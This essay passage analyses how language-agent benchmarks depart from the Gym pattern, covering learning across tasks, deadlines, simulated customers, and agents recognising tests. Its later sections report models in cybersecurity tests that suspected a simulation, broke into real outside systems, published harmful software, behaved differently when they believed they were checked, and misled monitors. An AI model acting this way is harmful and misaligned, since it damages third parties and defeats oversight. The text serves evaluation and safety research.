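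The usual method wipes an agent's memory before each task, so it doesn't measure how much the agent learns from earlier ones. In an invented example, agent A solves 60% of issues in a repository that is new to it and 62% after working on ten others there, while agent B improves from 45% to 75%. The usual method ranks A higher, but a company that plans to use one agent on the same code for a year should prefer B.

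Measuring this takes more than leaving the memory on. Later tasks may just be easier, so the tester has to vary the order and also run every task with the memory wiped. The effect of experience at position k in the sequence is then

L(k) = p_kept(k) − p_wiped(k)

where p_kept and p_wiped are the success rates with and without memory of the earlier tasks. L(k) can be negative, as it was for GPT-5.5 after the tutorials in Rodionov's labyrinths. For software issues, the order can't be completely free, because a later version of the code may already contain the fix for an earlier issue.

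Such a test also requires more runs, because when the agent carries notes forward, one wrong note can affect every later task. The tester therefore has to repeat entire sequences to measure how much the learning curve varies. MemGym avoids this repetition, but it measures what an agent retains within a run, not whether the agent improves on the next one.

### The comparison with Procgen

Reinforcement learning researchers also test agents with fixed weights on problems they haven't trained on. Procgen, which OpenAI released in 2019, consists of 16 simple video games with procedurally generated levels. Researchers typically train an agent on a few hundred levels, then test it on new ones. The agent doesn't learn during the test or carry memory from one episode to the next. On this view, a language-agent benchmark is the same kind of test, preceded by a very long training phase.

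The objection is correct that fixed weights and empty memories aren't peculiar to language agents. But Procgen also lets researchers control training. They can give each algorithm the same levels and the same number of steps, and then attribute a better result on new levels to the algorithm. They can also measure overfitting by comparing scores on the training levels and new ones. The developers of commercial models on a leaderboard have used different data, different amounts of computation and possibly the test tasks themselves, and outsiders can't check any of this.

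Researchers can partly recover this control by training one open-weight model in two ways and testing both versions on new tasks. Any contamination from pretraining is present in both versions, so it can't easily explain why one does better, unless it has pushed both close to a perfect score. The GEM comparison of algorithms has this design, and so does the before-and-after test with renamed actions. Such experiments stay close to Gym's original purpose, even though J(0) is no longer the score of an agent that knows nothing.

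For leaderboards that rank finished models from different companies, most of the difference between measuring learning and measuring prior training remains. A company choosing an agent may not mind, since it benefits from a model's knowledge however the model acquired it, if that knowledge also applies to the company's own tasks. But a higher position on such a leaderboard isn't evidence that one developer has a better learning algorithm, or that the higher-ranked agent would learn software new to both models faster.

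## Where the test world differs from the world of use

A high test score predicts how well an agent will perform in use only if the test resembles that use. This isn't a concern for CartPole, because people use CartPole agents only in CartPole. Roboticists train robots in simulators and then run them in the physical world, and they call the difference between the two the sim-to-real gap. Language agents now have a similar gap between the environments that test them and the settings where people use them.

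Gym's design assumes that the environment waits for the agent, that its rules stay the same, that the agent doesn't detect that it is being tested, and that the agent's actions have no effect outside the program. These assumptions hold by construction in CartPole, but any of them may not hold for a language agent.

### Environments with their own clock

Towers and colleagues explain that a Gymnasium simulation moves forward only when `step` is called. This assumption fails for web pages that keep loading while a model writes its reply, and for inboxes that keep receiving email.

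Meta's Agents Research Environments (ARE) platform lets time pass in the same way. *ARE* (2025) describes simulations whose clock runs independently of the agent and the user. A scenario contains events, such as a friend's reply, scheduled for a fixed time or a set delay after another event. The clock keeps running while the model generates text, and the scaffold adds any new notifications to the context before the next model call. Environments in Rodionov's EnvTraverse may also change between requests, but they can't notify the agent until it acts again.

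*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) uses ARE to build 1,120 scenarios on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a cab service. The scenarios in the Time group have deadlines. In one scenario, the agent has to ask colleagues who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes. The checker allows some tolerance, but an agent that acts much too late fails.

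Froger and colleagues ran the Time scenarios in a default mode, in which generating text uses up simulated time, and in an "instant" mode, in which it uses none. In instant mode, as in Gym, the environment does not change while the model generates text. Claude 4 Sonnet scored higher than GPT-5 at high reasoning effort in the default mode (8.1% to 0.0%), but GPT-5 scored higher in instant mode (34.4% to 26.7%).

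GPT-5's results at different levels of effort show the same trade-off. Execution scenarios require long sequences of actions but don't focus on deadlines:

| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Execution (%) | Time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| minimal | 31.9 | 5.2 |
| low | 52.7 | 2.3 |
| high | 69.2 | 0.0 |

These models are from 2025 and their scores are out of date, but any model that reasons at length can still miss a deadline. Froger and colleagues suggest that agents should learn to think briefly about routine steps and save long reasoning for hard ones.

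A model's speed also depends on the provider's hardware and how busy it is, so heavy demand could lower a score. The researchers pause the simulation during each response and then advance the clock by a matching amount, so that outages and rate limits don't count against the agent. For repeatable results, a tester could instead advance the clock by a fixed, published number of seconds per token, but the score would then describe the model at that speed rather than at the speed customers get.

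Reporting both modes would also help. The instant score shows whether the agent can handle the task at all, and the gap between the two scores shows how much its slowness lowers performance. Some of the remaining failures may be due to the scaffold, which sends one action at a time even when a scenario requires several at nearly the same moment.

### When a language model plays the customer

The environment in τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, consists of a database and a simulated customer. Yao and colleagues wrote the database as ordinary Python functions, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The customer is a language model, originally a version of GPT-4, that randomly samples each message based on the task instruction and the conversation so far. Because this model is part of the transition function T, replacing it changes the environment, just as changing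 gravity would change CartPole.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's average success rate over three runs was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, found larger differences with GPT-5.5 as the agent and seven models as customers. The table shows the agent's success rate with the customer that led to its lowest score and the one that led to its highest:

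| Domain | Tasks | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 114 | 83.3 | 96.5 |
| Airline | 50 | 64.0 | 92.0 |
| Retail | 114 | 58.8 | 88.6 |
| Banking | 97 | 41.2 | 45.8 |

Each task ran only once per customer, so some of this is chance, but a 30-point gap on 114 retail tasks is much too large for chance alone.

The simulated customers also broke their instructions. Jain and Sandhu had Claude Opus 4.8 write about six criteria per task for the customer's behaviour and grade every conversation against them. In 24.4% of successful episodes, the customer violated at least one criterion. Most often, it gave information before the agent asked for it. One customer opened with its name and phone number, which the agent was supposed to find out. When this happened in successful episodes, the agent made about one fewer tool call on average and received the same reward for an easier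 task.

The true rate of violations may be higher. In 54 of 658 telecom episodes, the customer failed to carry out an action the task required, and the grader flagged no error in 23 of these.

A simulated customer can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer on 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Most general-purpose models were easier customers, and with some of them the agent reached 77.8%. These models gave more complete information than people did and complained less. When GPT-4o played the customer, about 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. The gap could be wider in practice, because the participants were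 playing a role and a traveller who has really lost a booking may be less patient.

Simulated customers don't make every task easier, however. Seshadri and colleagues selected 18 retail tasks on which GPT-4o's success rate with a simulated customer ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. With human participants in the United States, the average was similar, at 45.2%, but success rates on some groups of tasks differed much more. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had never solved in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on those it had solved in three runs out of five. Some of this mismatch would appear even in repeated runs with the same simulated customer, because an agent that fails a task five times out of five has probably had some bad luck.

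The agent's success rate also differed between groups of people, which the average doesn't show. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. A benchmark can't measure this difference if its customers all write in much the same style.

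The simplest fix is to treat the customer's model and prompt as part of the environment. Changing either would then require a new version number, like any other change to a Gymnasium environment. An open-weight model is the safer choice because the benchmark's developers can keep a copy. Jain and Sandhu found that Gemma-31B, an open-weight model, met all its criteria in 84.5% of conversations, for less than two cents each. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash did better, at 86.4%, and it cost about three times as much.

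A version number makes scores comparable but doesn't make the simulated customer realistic, and prompting may not either. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulated customer's prompt to reflect their findings about people, its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulation for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and reporting whether the ranking of agents stays the same. That check is important because these studies mostly changed the customer and kept the agent fixed, so they provide good evidence that the customer affects scores but little evidence about whether it affects rankings.

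### Agents that recognise a test

A CartPole agent receives four numbers and has no concept of a test, but a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about software testing and AI and may recognize one. The signs include placeholder data, an oddly empty website and messages that read as if another model wrote them. Some models' reasoning now includes statements that their surroundings are simulated.

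Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, examines cases in which the company's models entered real systems during tests. To study the behaviour safely, Anthropic built simulations of the situation, including a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Over 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the belief that the situation was at least partly fake. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the computers were real but thought the people were bots or actors.

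The models were right, since the whole exercise was a simulation, and this makes the results hard to apply to ordinary use. Let q be the share of episodes in which an agent believes it is in a test, and let h₁ and h₀ be its rates of harmful behaviour with and without that belief. Its overall rate is

harm = q·h₁ + (1 − q)·h₀

Imagine two agents that believe they are in a test in 75% of test episodes but only 2% of episodes in real use. Agent A is careless when it thinks nothing is real, and agent B is on its best behaviour when it thinks someone is checking:

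| | h₁ | h₀ | Harm in the test | Harm in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40% | 1% | 30.3% | 1.8% |
| Agent B | 1% | 10% | 3.3% | 9.8% |

Agent B looks about nine times safer than agent A in the test, but A is about five times safer in use. Anthropic's simulated exercises seem to fit agent A's pattern, and the company warns that future models may behave like agent B. A single harm rate doesn't show which pattern an agent follows.

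Testers could estimate q by reading the model's reasoning, but models don't always write down what they consider, and what they write can depend on who will read it. Anthropic paused a recorded run by Mythos 5 at various points and asked the model whether its actions might cause real harm. The model acknowledged that they might in 13% of its replies, and in 27% when the question described the reply as a private note.

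A model's stated belief about whether its environment is real may not explain its actions either. The researchers returned to the moment before Mythos 5 committed to its most harmful plan and added evidence that the internet connection was real. The share of replies stating that the connection might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued with the plan about 45% of the time with or without this evidence. It dropped the plan only after an explicit statement that it had reached the live internet, and in 22% of those reruns it then looked for a simulated substitute. An unreleased research model, by contrast, always stopped when the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that its target was real.

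In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by pointing out, correctly, that a website was simulated. Anthropic suggests that because so many training environments are simulations, models may tend to assume they are in one when they are unsure. If so, training in Gym-style environments makes Gym-style tests less informative.

Testers can make tests more realistic, for instance by using messages that people wrote, though an agent will then find it harder to notice if it has left the test. They can also run two versions of the same task, one with added signs that it is real and one with added signs that it is fake, as in the Mythos 5 experiment. If the agent behaves the same way in both, its suspicions matter less for predicting what it will do in use. If it doesn't, the tester should report both results.

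### Tests that reached real systems

CartPole's two actions can only change four numbers, so the action space alone keeps the environment closed. A language agent with a command line can affect anything its machine can connect to, so whether its environment is closed depends on the network configuration.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were doing exercises in which they had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that built the exercises, had left the connection open. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing 141,006 runs, and discovered a fourth in August. A later scan of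 about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

The four incidents involved four models, which behaved quite differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise included it because the name matched that of the fictional target.
- Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation, and published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.
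- The research model stopped when it recognised a real company. This may have been luck, since it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from that point.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up when its task became impossible, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It tried seven more times and also broke into an outside system.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had been misled about their surroundings. By September, it had decided that this judgement relied too much on what the models said they believed. Separate copies of Mythos 5 read the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the episode, and judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the episode, the model had clearly said so after only 1% of its actions. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to reasoning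 biased towards continuing the task and to a willingness to risk harm to finish it. It found no attempts at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned tasks.

### Whether these are only engineering faults

A defender of the Gym pattern could correctly reply that these models reached the internet because somebody left a connection open, not because of a flaw in `reset` or `step`. All four incidents happened in one partner's exercises, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented them.

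But similar cases elsewhere did not result from a misconfigured network. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed another case, in which its models broke out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Some benchmarks can't be isolated because their tasks need the live web.

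The Gym pattern is also incomplete for language agents. CartPole's action space specifies both what the agent can submit and what its actions can affect. When an action is a shell command, the interface specifies only what the agent can submit, so the tester has to limit the command's effects some other way. Stating those limits in the prompt is unreliable. When the researchers inserted a reminder to stay within scope into Mythos 5's recorded run, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the latest message, but in only 40% if it had arrived three turns earlier.

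The engineering reply is therefore right about the immediate cause but doesn't show that the pattern is sufficient. CartPole is closed by default, but the designer of a language-agent test has to build the boundary and keep checking it. In August, Anthropic said it wants its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task is solvable, and have a monitor that can end a run immediately. It also wants them to write the boundary as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a claim that there is no access. An instruction would still have applied in the July incidents, when the claim was false.

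Monitors need testing as well, because a model's reasoning can mislead them. In the recorded incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

Another repair that fits easily into the Gym loop is to give the agent a working way to end the episode, like BrowserGym's `report_infeasible` action. Anthropic reran part of the research model's episode with a command for abandoning a task that a fault had made impossible, and promised the model no penalty for using it. The reruns began where the model discovered that its original target had stopped responding, and in every one it gave up within four turns.
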